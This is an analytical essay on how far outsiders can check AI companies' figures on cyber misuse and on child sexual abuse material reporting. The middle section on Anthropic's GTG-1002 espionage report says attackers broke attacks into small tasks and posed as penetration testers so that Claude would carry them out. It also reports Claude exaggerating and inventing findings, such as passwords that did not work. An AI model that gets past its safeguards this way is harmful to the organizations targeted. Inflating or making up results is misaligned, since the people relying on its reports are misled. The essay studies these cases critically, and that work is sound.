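The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The number of techniques an account used was a poor predictor, with a correlation of only 0.27. A Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, while several accounts the study rates as low-risk used more than 30. The campaign's operators stood out because they built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence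 with little human direction. ATT&CK has no category for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

Skill was also a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most help from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. That may be true, but the way they chose the accounts would weaken the correlation either way. Anthropic has little reason to investigate an unskilled user whose activity looks harmless, and such a user probably leaves too little detail to classify. The data will therefore lack accounts that are low on both skill and risk, which makes the two appear less closely related than they are among hackers in general.

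### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the study's first six months to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run increasingly sophisticated operations more easily, though they concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could have produced the whole increase. In a hypothetical case, 500 low-risk and 250 higher-risk hackers use Claude in both periods, and none of them changes their behaviour. In the first period, Anthropic catches 20% of each group. In the second, it has improved its search for higher-risk hackers and catches half of them, but it still catches 20% of the low-risk ones.

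| | Low-risk | Higher-risk | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers using Claude in each period | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| Caught in the first period | 100 (20%) | 50 (20%) | 33% |
| Caught in the second period | 100 (20%) | 125 (50%) | 56% |

The share of higher-risk accounts among those caught rises from 33% to 56%, as it did in Anthropic's data, even though nothing has changed except Anthropic's search. There is a general rule behind the example:

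higher-risk ÷ low-risk among those caught = (higher-risk ÷ low-risk among all hackers) × (detection rate for higher-risk ÷ detection rate for low-risk)

With the study's exact percentages, the ratio on the left grew about 2.5-fold, from 33.5 ÷ 66.5, or 0.50, to 56.1 ÷ 43.9, or 1.28. If the mix of hackers stayed the same, Anthropic must have become about 2.5 times better at catching the higher-risk group relative to the low-risk group. "Catching" here includes recording enough detail for the account to qualify for the study. A company that was actively looking for the most dangerous users could plausibly make all or much of that improvement in a year.

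Guru and colleagues' second argument is that the users' activities changed too. Between the two halves, searching a compromised system for user accounts became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent. Development of tools such as malware fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit their claim that more attackers were using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. But they fit better detection equally well, because a company that gets better at spotting intruders inside a network will record more of what intruders do there.

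These changes are also small compared with the jump in risk. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. One possible reason for the mismatch is that many accounts scored close to the line between low and medium risk. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points on the 100-point scale, raising the average by about 6 points would be enough to move the share above the line from 33.5% to 56.1%. A modest change in behaviour could raise the average that much, but so could a change in how Anthropic's classifiers assign the points for impact.

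A shift towards Claude Code might also add points, since the formula treats it as one of the riskiest products. But Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of the chatbot, the API and the coding tools, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Hackers' behavior probably did change somewhat, since models became much better at long technical tasks during that year and some criminals likely noticed. But the data can't show how much of the 23-point rise came from the hackers and how much from Anthropic's methods. A fairer comparison would include only accounts that the detection systems of March 2025 would have caught, and would score them with the same classifiers in both halves of the year.

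### Are there more hackers?

Guru and colleagues open their list of findings with a stronger claim, that "the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing". Their evidence is the same rise from 33% to 56%, but a rise in a share can't show that the number of actors grew. If the true population fell from 1,200 low-risk and 600 higher-risk hackers to 200 low-risk and 255 higher-risk, the higher-risk share would rise from 33% to 56% while both groups shrank by more than half.

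The study doesn't report how many of the 832 accounts belong to each half. Those counts would be of limited use, because they would also depend on how many accounts the investigators had time to examine and how many left enough detail. The study also counts each account as one "actor". A hacker who returned under three new names after a ban could appear as four actors, and a gang that shared one login would appear as one.

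Anthropic's ban totals rose steeply over roughly the same period as the study, but they don't show whether more hackers used Claude, because they also include resellers, minors and people in unsupported countries. The number of hackers using Claude probably did grow, if only because Claude had many more users in 2026 than in early 2025. But that is an inference from Claude's growth, and the study adds almost no evidence for it.

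### 67% of what?

Within a day of the study's release, Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (2026) reported that 67% of the accounts Anthropic banned for policy violations over the year had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. The article's next sentence gives the correct basis for the percentage, 560 of the 832 accounts studied, but the headline and opening treat those 832 as if they were all of Anthropic's bans.

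The study found that 560 of the 832 banned accounts, or 67%, developed malware. Applying that percentage to the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 would give about 970,000 such accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of all bans involved hacking, because the company doesn't publish its reasons for banning accounts.

The headline is also wrong about the 832 accounts. Every account was in the study because of malicious cyber activity, so the share involved in it was 100% by design. The 67% is the share that used Claude to develop malware.

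Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* handled the numbers better and quoted Anthropic's warning that the 832 accounts were only a subset of those it banned. Its headline still claims more than the evidence supports. The study records what people did with Claude and how worrying it looked, but for most of the accounts it doesn't establish that an attack succeeded.

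### What the study does establish

The counts are most useful as minimums. If Anthropic classified the accounts correctly, its customers used at least 560 accounts to develop malware in one year, and at least 54 to move through networks. These minimums hold even if the 832 accounts are unrepresentative, because any accounts that Anthropic missed or left out could only add to them. They are enough to show that criminals do more with AI models than experiment or write phishing emails.

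The study is also better evidence about everyday hacking than Anthropic's case reports. The September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose accounts for their detail rather than their novelty, so the 832 accounts include many used for fairly ordinary things, such as disguising a malicious file so that antivirus software won't recognize it.

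Security teams can use the list of techniques without knowing how common each one is among all hackers. A bank that learns that attackers use Claude to search for user accounts and steal stored passwords can test whether its own systems would detect this. The bank can't check whether Anthropic classified the accounts correctly, because Anthropic removed identifying details before publishing the data and hasn't released the conversations behind it. Guru and colleagues shared some of the results with the telecommunications company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. This brought the results to more security teams, but readers of either publication still have to rely on Anthropic's classifications.

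## Reports of child sexual abuse material from AI companies

Outsiders depend a little less on the companies' word for information about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A US company that finds CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit funded mostly by the federal government. NCMEC makes the reports available to police and publishes its own totals, which readers can compare with the companies' figures.

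### The duty to report

NCMEC receives the reports through its CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies must file a report when they become aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking. Congress added enticement and trafficking to the requirement in 2024. In 2025, reports of enticement rose 158% and reports of trafficking rose 323%, and NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the new law.

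The law doesn't require companies to look for CSAM. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) compared the disclosures of 16 internet platforms and found that Apple, which did not scan users' uploads, filed 267 reports in 2023. Meta, which did scan them, filed more than 84% of that year's 36.2 million reports. Outsiders can infer very little from Apple's low number about how much CSAM its customers had.

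Each report describes one incident. The form has fields for the type and time of the incident, the service involved, the suspect, the child and any attached files. A company can mark a file as viral, a possible meme or AI-generated. Companies decide how much of the form to fill in, so one report may give police a name, an internet address and the image itself, while another contains almost nothing they can use.

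### Reports, files and people

The number of reports can differ from the number of offenders or images. OpenAI explains that one report can include several files, the same file can appear in several reports, and it may report the same user more than once. It also files supplemental reports when it has more information about the worst cases, which add to the total.

Two other companies' totals depend heavily on the unit counted. In 2025 Amazon's photo storage service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, or about seven per account. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 reports that year. An xAI executive told the US Senate that the company had since resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information (Fernández, 2026). If those users account for all of the 2025 reports, xAI filed almost five reports per user.

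A company can also change how many files it puts in each report. These are the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic for the first half of each year:

| Period | OpenAI, reports | OpenAI, pieces of content | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 613 pieces of content |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 15,079 reports |

Between the first two periods, OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold but the pieces of content rose only 23-fold, because the average number of pieces per report fell from 3.4 to about one. Both figures are correct, but citing only the rise in reports would make the growth look more than three times as large as the growth in content.

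### Why OpenAI reports more than Anthropic

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported 122 times as many pieces of content as Anthropic. A year later it filed 8.4 times as many reports. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, which must explain some of the gap in both years. But user numbers can explain why the gap shrank so much only if Claude's audience grew about 14 times as fast as ChatGPT's.

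Anthropic's detection changed during that year. In August 2025 it described only hash-matching against known images. By January 2026, when it reported 5,005 pieces of content for the previous half-year, it had added classifiers, which can recognize new images. But the classifier for new material accounts for only 2,018 of the 15,079 reports in the latest period. Hash-matching accounts for 12,614, about twenty times the 613 pieces that Anthropic reported a year earlier, though the comparison is rough because the unit changed. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Users may have uploaded many more known images, or Anthropic may have scanned more uploads or used a larger database. The three categories in the latest period add up to 254 fewer reports than the total Anthropic gives.

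The two companies also offer different products and report different things. According to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI reports users' requests for CSAM and their uploads of it, and ChatGPT can generate images. Anthropic describes scanning only for material that users upload to its own services. OpenAI attributed the increase in its reports to new features that accept images, the growing popularity of its products and a greater capacity to review reports. The first two probably brought more abuse onto the service, but greater review capacity would raise the count even if users' behavior stayed the same.

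Finally, companies differ in how readily they report content. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarizes NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, including that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation and that Meta reported violent content with no connection to it. A company that reports anything doubtful will have a higher total than one that waits until a reviewer is confident.

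xAI shows how hard it is to separate these causes. By April 22, 2026 it had already filed more than 127,000 reports that year, about as many as OpenAI filed in six months, although ChatGPT is far more popular than Grok. Grok may attract more abuse, xAI may file more reports about each user, or OpenAI may miss more. The totals fit all three explanations.

### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Its headline was that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". According to Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), other news reports repeated the claim, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

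Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78%. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed in January that Amazon's reports concerned data the company had gathered to train its models. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web, removed apparent matches with known CSAM and reported them. It said none of its reports involved AI-generated material. MediaPost's article about Bloomberg's findings still described all 485,000 reports as AI-generated CSAM.

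The reporting form made this mistake easy. It had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which NCMEC's technical documentation defined as meaning that a file was believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn and a colleague had already learned from interviews that companies also ticked it for other reasons, such as when a user entered a text prompt asking for CSAM or uploaded an old photograph to a chatbot. NCMEC knew about the ambiguity by February 2025, five months before the Times article.

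Most of the reports also turned out to be false positives. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told the Senate that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM it had reported from training data in 2025. It retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, which means its scanning had a precision of 0.4%.

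Even the correct reports were of little use at first. NCMEC told the Senate that police could not act on any of them because Amazon had supplied no location or suspect. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file or its hash. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "an outlier" and said it raised questions about where the data came from. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed material.

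NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* originally gave a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, and divided them as follows:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data, not counting Amazon's 1.1 million | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
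| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unclear way | Over 133,000 |

By August 2026 NCMEC had removed Amazon's 1.1 million reports from its count, which lowered the total to "more than 400,000". It had also raised the number of reports in which it was unclear what the AI did to more than 200,000, about half of the new total.

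Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. Later figures make that conclusion look too confident, because even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about six times the 2024 total. The 2024 total may also be too high. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if the division labelled them all as AI-related, they made up nearly half of the total of 67,000.

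A sixfold rise in reports doesn't show that abuse rose sixfold. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, partly because it could review more. NCMEC says that more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That figure includes the 145,000 reports without text prompts, and it's unclear how many of those involved a new image. In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to count flagged chatbot conversations separately from AI-generated images (Ossoff, 2026). Separate counts would have prevented most of the confusion a year earlier.

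### Duplicates and unusable reports

Social platforms had been sending NCMEC poor reports for years. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, published by the Stanford Internet Observatory in April 2024, drew on dozens of interviews with technology companies, police and NCMEC. It found that the CyberTipline leads to the rescue of children, but that police struggle to tell which reports to investigate first, partly because many platforms send too little information. According to the full report, NCMEC considered only 49% of reports in 2022 actionable, and hundreds of reports could concern a single offender.

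Many reports also concern people who didn't intend to harm a child. Grimm cites a sample of 150 accounts that Meta had reported to NCMEC. Meta judged that more than 75% showed no malicious intent. Some users had shared an image in outrage or as a tasteless joke, and some were teenagers who had sent pictures to each other consensually.

Viral content adds many duplicates to the reports. In 2025 only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique. To reduce the burden, NCMEC introduced "bundling", which lets a company combine reports about the same viral content. If 10,000 people share one video, the company might previously have filed 10,000 reports and can now file one. The yearly total of reports fell 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography group, relays NCMEC's warning that the drop reflects changes in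 reporting, including bundling, and doesn't mean less harm.

Bundling also makes it harder to tell whether the quality of reports has improved. For 2025, NCMEC lists 18.8 million reports with enough information for police and 4.5 million "informational" ones, which suggests that about four-fifths were usable, compared with 49% before. But NCMEC also classes reports of viral images as informational, so removing duplicates would raise the usable share even if companies' reports were no better than before. The two figures also add up to 2 million more than the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year, and NCMEC doesn't explain the discrepancy.

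### What NCMEC can check

Comparing a company's count with NCMEC's catches some errors. Grimm compared seven companies' yearly totals with NCMEC's and found that almost all the pairs matched to within 5%. Excluding two outliers, the companies' counts were 1.2% lower on average. The larger outlier was Pornhub in 2020, when NCMEC counted about three times as many reports as the company did. Pornhub explained that it had submitted the same reports several times "in an abundance of caution".

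When a company's count of its reports matches NCMEC's, the match shows only that the company sent them. Amazon and NCMEC agreed that Amazon's AI division had filed about 1.1 million reports in 2025, but nearly all of them were false positives. NCMEC couldn't tell this from the count, and it couldn't inspect the files because Amazon hadn't attached them. It learned of the problem only in January 2026, around the time of Bloomberg's investigation.

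NCMEC can check more when companies attach the files. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. NCMEC also names companies whose reports usually lack a location. Its 2025 list includes Amazon's AI division, xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and the image-generation company Invoke AI. At first, more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable, and xAI resubmitted them after NCMEC complained. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) adds that xAI now includes image-generation prompts where relevant and that Amazon has people review matches before it reports them. These improvements came about because NCMEC needed to use the reports and could complain to Congress when it couldn't.

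NCMEC is not entirely independent of the companies. Amazon has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud computing credits. NCMEC has still criticized Amazon publicly, but an auditor with the same ties would have trouble presenting itself as impartial.

NCMEC has much less ability to find what companies miss. Its *Data Insights* warns that its figures do not measure prevalence, the number of abused children or how much exploitation there is on a particular platform. Grimm found no data on missed cases, and even Meta, which estimates prevalence for other kinds of violation, had published no estimate for CSAM. Google says that its own systems found 99.57% of the content it reported in the second half of 2025, but this proactive rate does not measure how much of the CSAM on its services Google detected.

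Tips from the public provide a partial check on companies' reports. NCMEC received about 170,000 tips in 2025, and they helped it notice that the gaming platform Roblox reported very few cases of sadistic exploitation compared with its users. A child who is threatened on Roblox, or a parent who finds the messages, can contact NCMEC. But when an adult privately asks a chatbot to alter a photograph of a child, the child may never learn of it, and only the adult and the company have a record.

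## Anthropic's 2025 report on an AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that the company named GTG-1002. In a later study of banned accounts, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. No organization like NCMEC publishes its own count of hacking done with AI models, and readers found very little other evidence to confirm the report. Journalists, security experts and members of Congress repeated or disputed its best-known figure, that AI did 80–90% of the work, but none of them had the data to test it.

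### What Anthropic claimed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organizations, and contacted the authorities. It published its findings on November 13. Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The Wall Street Journal, in a story that the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported "as many as four" successful intrusions.

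The hackers had built software that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. They claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing a client's defences, so each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude searched for weaknesses, used them to get in, and collected and sorted data, mostly with common open-source tools. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a shorter summary of the report, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

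Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran without substantial human intervention. It also disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Some of these claims became stronger as other people repeated them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but that was the number it targeted. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an AI-powered attack on US organizations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had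 referred in his written statement only to "foreign governments and global companies".

### Who could check each claim

Different people hold the evidence for different parts of the story:

| Claim | Who could check it | What Anthropic gave the public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second | Anthropic alone, apart from the hackers | The statement itself |
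| AI did 80–90% of the work | Only the hackers could check it fully, because Anthropic sees just the part done with Claude | Two examples with rough timings |
| The hackers broke into a handful of organizations | The victims, each for its own network | Types of organization, but no names |
| The hackers worked for the Chinese state | Governments with intelligence on the group, and security firms that track its servers | A conclusion, with some of the reasons given later |
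| The hackers used common open-source tools | Victims, and firms that received technical details | Types of tool, but no names |
| An AI agent is able to carry out such attacks | Anyone with a capable model and a test network | A general description of the method |

Outsiders had some evidence for the last claim before Anthropic published its report. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had built a similar system earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Experiments like this make Anthropic's account plausible, but they can't show that Chinese spies did the same thing to 30 real organizations.

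Even Anthropic had difficulty counting the successful intrusions, because the detailed records Claude wrote during each attack included successes that hadn't happened. Anthropic reported that it had "validated" the handful of real ones but didn't explain how. The count would be fairly reliable if the victims had confirmed the intrusions, but much less so if Anthropic's staff had only read Claude's records and judged which claims looked true.

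Anthropic gave most of its reasons for blaming China after the report came out. Graham told Congress that the hackers had disguised their connections with a sophisticated network, chosen targets that fitted China's known interests, and kept Chinese working hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly worked from 9 to 6 and took weekends off. He also said that their infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

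The working hours are weak evidence, because offices in Singapore and Taiwan and private contractors in China keep the same hours. The overlap with earlier groups is more persuasive, and a security firm that had tracked those groups could have checked it if Anthropic had published the hackers' server addresses. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. In September 2026 Anthropic described the campaign more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored". It gave no reason for the change, which may just be loose wording.

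### What the percentage measures

Anthropic never defined the 80–90% figure. In the full report it is a share of "all tactical work", and people account for the other 10–20% of "total effort". In the summary it is a share of the campaign. Graham told Congress in his oral statement that it was a share of "the work that previously required humans to do", and in his written statement that it was a share of the campaign's tasks. Subcommittee members repeated the figure but didn't ask what it measured.

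These definitions can give quite different results. The first two rows below come from two examples in the report, a break-in and a database theft, that list what Claude did, what the human operator did and roughly how long each took. The third row uses Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and the last is hypothetical.

| What is counted | Claude's share |
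|---|---|
| Steps in the two examples (23 by Claude, 4 by people) | 85% |
| Time in the two examples (3–10 hours for Claude, 7–30 minutes for people) | 95–96% |
| Labour saved, if one operator replaced a team of ten | 90% |
| Actions, if Claude made 1,000 requests and people made six decisions | Over 99% |

The first and third results fall within Anthropic's range, but that may be a coincidence. Anthropic said it analysed the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it didn't publish the calculation. It probably used an indirect method because the hackers' software wrote many of the prompts, so it couldn't simply count the messages that people had typed.

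All four rows leave out the work Klein considered hardest. He told CyberScoop that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was "human intensive". They also had to set up servers and connect Claude to the hacking tools. Suppose Claude worked for 300 hours across all the targets and people spent 15 hours reviewing the results. Claude's share would be 300 ÷ 315, or 95%. If people had first spent 400 hours building the software, counting those hours would lower Claude's share to 300 ÷ 715, or 42%. Anthropic couldn't have measured "total effort", because it only has records of how people use Claude and could see very little of that preparation.

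The same problem affects the time people spent checking Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had to validate all of Claude's claims carefully, yet the reviews in its examples took only 2 to 20 minutes. Klein said that Claude didn't move from mapping a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the results. If an operator spent an afternoon testing stolen passwords by hand, that work would not appear in Anthropic's records.

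The figure of "4-6 critical decision points" is also ambiguous. The report describes Claude keeping separate records for each active campaign, so "campaign" appears to mean the attack on a single target. If so, 30 complete attacks would have required 120 to 180 critical decisions. The real number was presumably lower, since most of the attacks failed, but still far more than six.

Anthropic's main point, that Claude carried out most of the hands-on steps inside some networks, didn't depend on a precise percentage. Its logs would be good evidence for that, and a share of 60% would have been alarming, as would 90%. Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He had also told the Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", which is true only of the stage after they had built the software.

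### A correction by a factor of about a thousand

In its November 13 summary, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note admitting the error.

The two versions describe very different operations. At 2,000 requests per second, Claude would have handled 7.2 million requests in an hour, compared with 7,200 at two per second. A careful reader could have noticed that the summary disagreed with the full report, which mentioned "multiple operations per second", but couldn't have worked out which was right.

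Only Anthropic and the hackers had records of the requests to Claude. A victim's network logs show the connections that hacking tools made to its computers, not the requests. One request might start a scan that makes thousands of connections, while another might ask Claude to sort files the hackers had already stolen, which would leave no trace on the victim's network. Even if all 30 targets had pooled their logs, they couldn't have calculated the request rate. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the rate quickly and openly, but a mistake that nobody at the company noticed would probably have stayed in the report.

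The corrected figure also weakens Anthropic's argument in the full report that the speed of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model". A single instruction to a coding agent can set off dozens of requests as the agent reads files and runs commands. Thirty sessions that each made one request every ten seconds would together produce three requests per second, and a few people could start and supervise that many sessions. A rate of several requests per second therefore shows that software was sending them, but not how often a person stepped in.

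### Missing indicators and the private reply

Most of the criticism concerned what Anthropic had left out. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray (2025) points out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so other organizations couldn't check whether the same hackers had attacked them. He contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

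If the report had listed the address of a server to which the hackers sent stolen data, a hospital could have searched its network records for that address. A record of one of its computers contacting the server in September 2025 would have given the hospital a reason to investigate and evidence of the campaign that didn't come from Anthropic. Finding no match would have meant less, because hackers can use a different server for each victim.

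Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing security products could already detect the techniques it described. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggests that Anthropic left out the indicators to avoid being "called out" over how ordinary the attacks were. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. The Stack quoted a security specialist who writes as djnn and who listed other things threat reports normally contain, including the names of the attackers' tools and advice for defenders.

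Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for different information: which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done as well, where the model had made things up, and how often people had to intervene. She suggested that Anthropic publish prompts, code samples and failures. These would have helped outsiders check the 80–90% figure. Indicators would not, because a victim's logs can show that a scanner tested 500 services but not whether Claude or a person started it.

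Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic benefits if people believe that powerful models need strict controls, but LeCun worked for a competitor. Neither company's motives establish whether the attacks happened.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham later confirmed that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Klein's answer weakens Beaumont's suspicion that Anthropic was hiding the indicators from experts, since some experts received them. But the public doesn't know who those experts were or whether they found matching activity, and a small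 company without an agreement couldn't check its own network for the indicators.

Anthropic may have had practical reasons to withhold some details. The hackers used a network built to disguise their location, so the IP addresses Anthropic saw may have gone out of date quickly. Fingerprints of open-source tools would also have matched the files of legitimate security testers. Neither problem would have prevented Anthropic from publishing a few failed prompts or the number of times an operator rejected Claude's work.

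The Stack compares the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published five weeks earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators and concluded with high confidence that the hackers had used a language model. It had only the traces the hackers left, not their prompts, so it inferred this from the pace and variety of their attacks and from some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had the prompts but could see little of what happened outside Claude. An AI company and a security firm that had investigated the same intrusion could have produced a much stronger report together than either could alone.

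### What later evidence adds

The December 2025 hearing added details but no confirmation from the government. Graham testified under oath, which makes lying riskier, but he was still describing his own company's investigation. When Representative Dale Strong asked what CISA and the Department of Homeland Security can see when hackers misuse AI tools, Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics.

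The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to classify the 832 banned accounts. The entry lists more than 20 techniques, but it is not independent confirmation, because every technique cites Anthropic's report. It describes the hackers only as having a "likely China nexus".

Evidence that AI agents can do this kind of work has become much stronger. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that criminals, activists and state spies had all adopted the same way of working, and that free software such as PentAGI now provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. In one case, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work". Anthropic, which is also the source of these cases, defined neither that phrase nor the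 earlier 80–90% figure. However, anyone can now download PentAGI and test it. Murray reasonably doubted in 2025 that hackers could get Claude to work so reliably, but that doubt is much less reasonable now. The later cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 easier to believe, although they can't confirm who the hackers were, how many organizations they entered or how much of the work they did themselves.

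The September report also addresses the main complaint about its predecessor. Anthropic published indicators for five of the hacking groups it describes, including network addresses, domains and Telegram chat identifiers, but still published none for GTG-1002, the group in the earlier report. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely praised the September report, although it gave no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects.

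Anthropic's account of one of the five groups has some outside corroboration. It describes Russian-speaking hackers who broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that could infect their phones and laptops. Microsoft had reported the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. Martin writes that Microsoft linked the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic's evidence also pointed to Midnight Blizzard.

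This is better support than GTG-1002 received, because Microsoft also investigated the activity and published its findings before Anthropic did. It isn't a fully independent check on the attribution, since Anthropic had Microsoft's report when it wrote its own. It also doesn't test Anthropic's indicators, which weren't public in July, or confirm how much of the work Claude did. No company or government appears to have announced a match between the September indicators and its own records. They have had less than three months, and an organization that finds Russian spies in its network has good reasons not to disclose it.

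## Incidents that outsiders found first

The public knew about GTG-1002 only because Anthropic published a report on it. Outsiders disclosed two later cases. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity startup, found a hacker's own records and announced in February 2026 that the hacker had used Claude and ChatGPT against Mexican government agencies. In July a company attacked by an AI agent disclosed the break-in before anyone outside OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

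### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The hacker began with Mexico's federal tax authority in December 2025 and was inside the office network of Monterrey's water utility by January. Early reports said the campaign lasted about a month, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that it continued until mid-February. Gambit announced its findings on February 24 and published a technical report on April 10. Gambit held back the full report to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

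Gambit's researchers were trying new ways to watch hackers online when they found material that several attackers had left publicly accessible. One collection contained long conversations with Claude about Mexican government networks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports Gambit's counts of more than 1,000 prompts, more than 5,000 resulting commands, and more than 400 attack scripts. The hacker had also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers.

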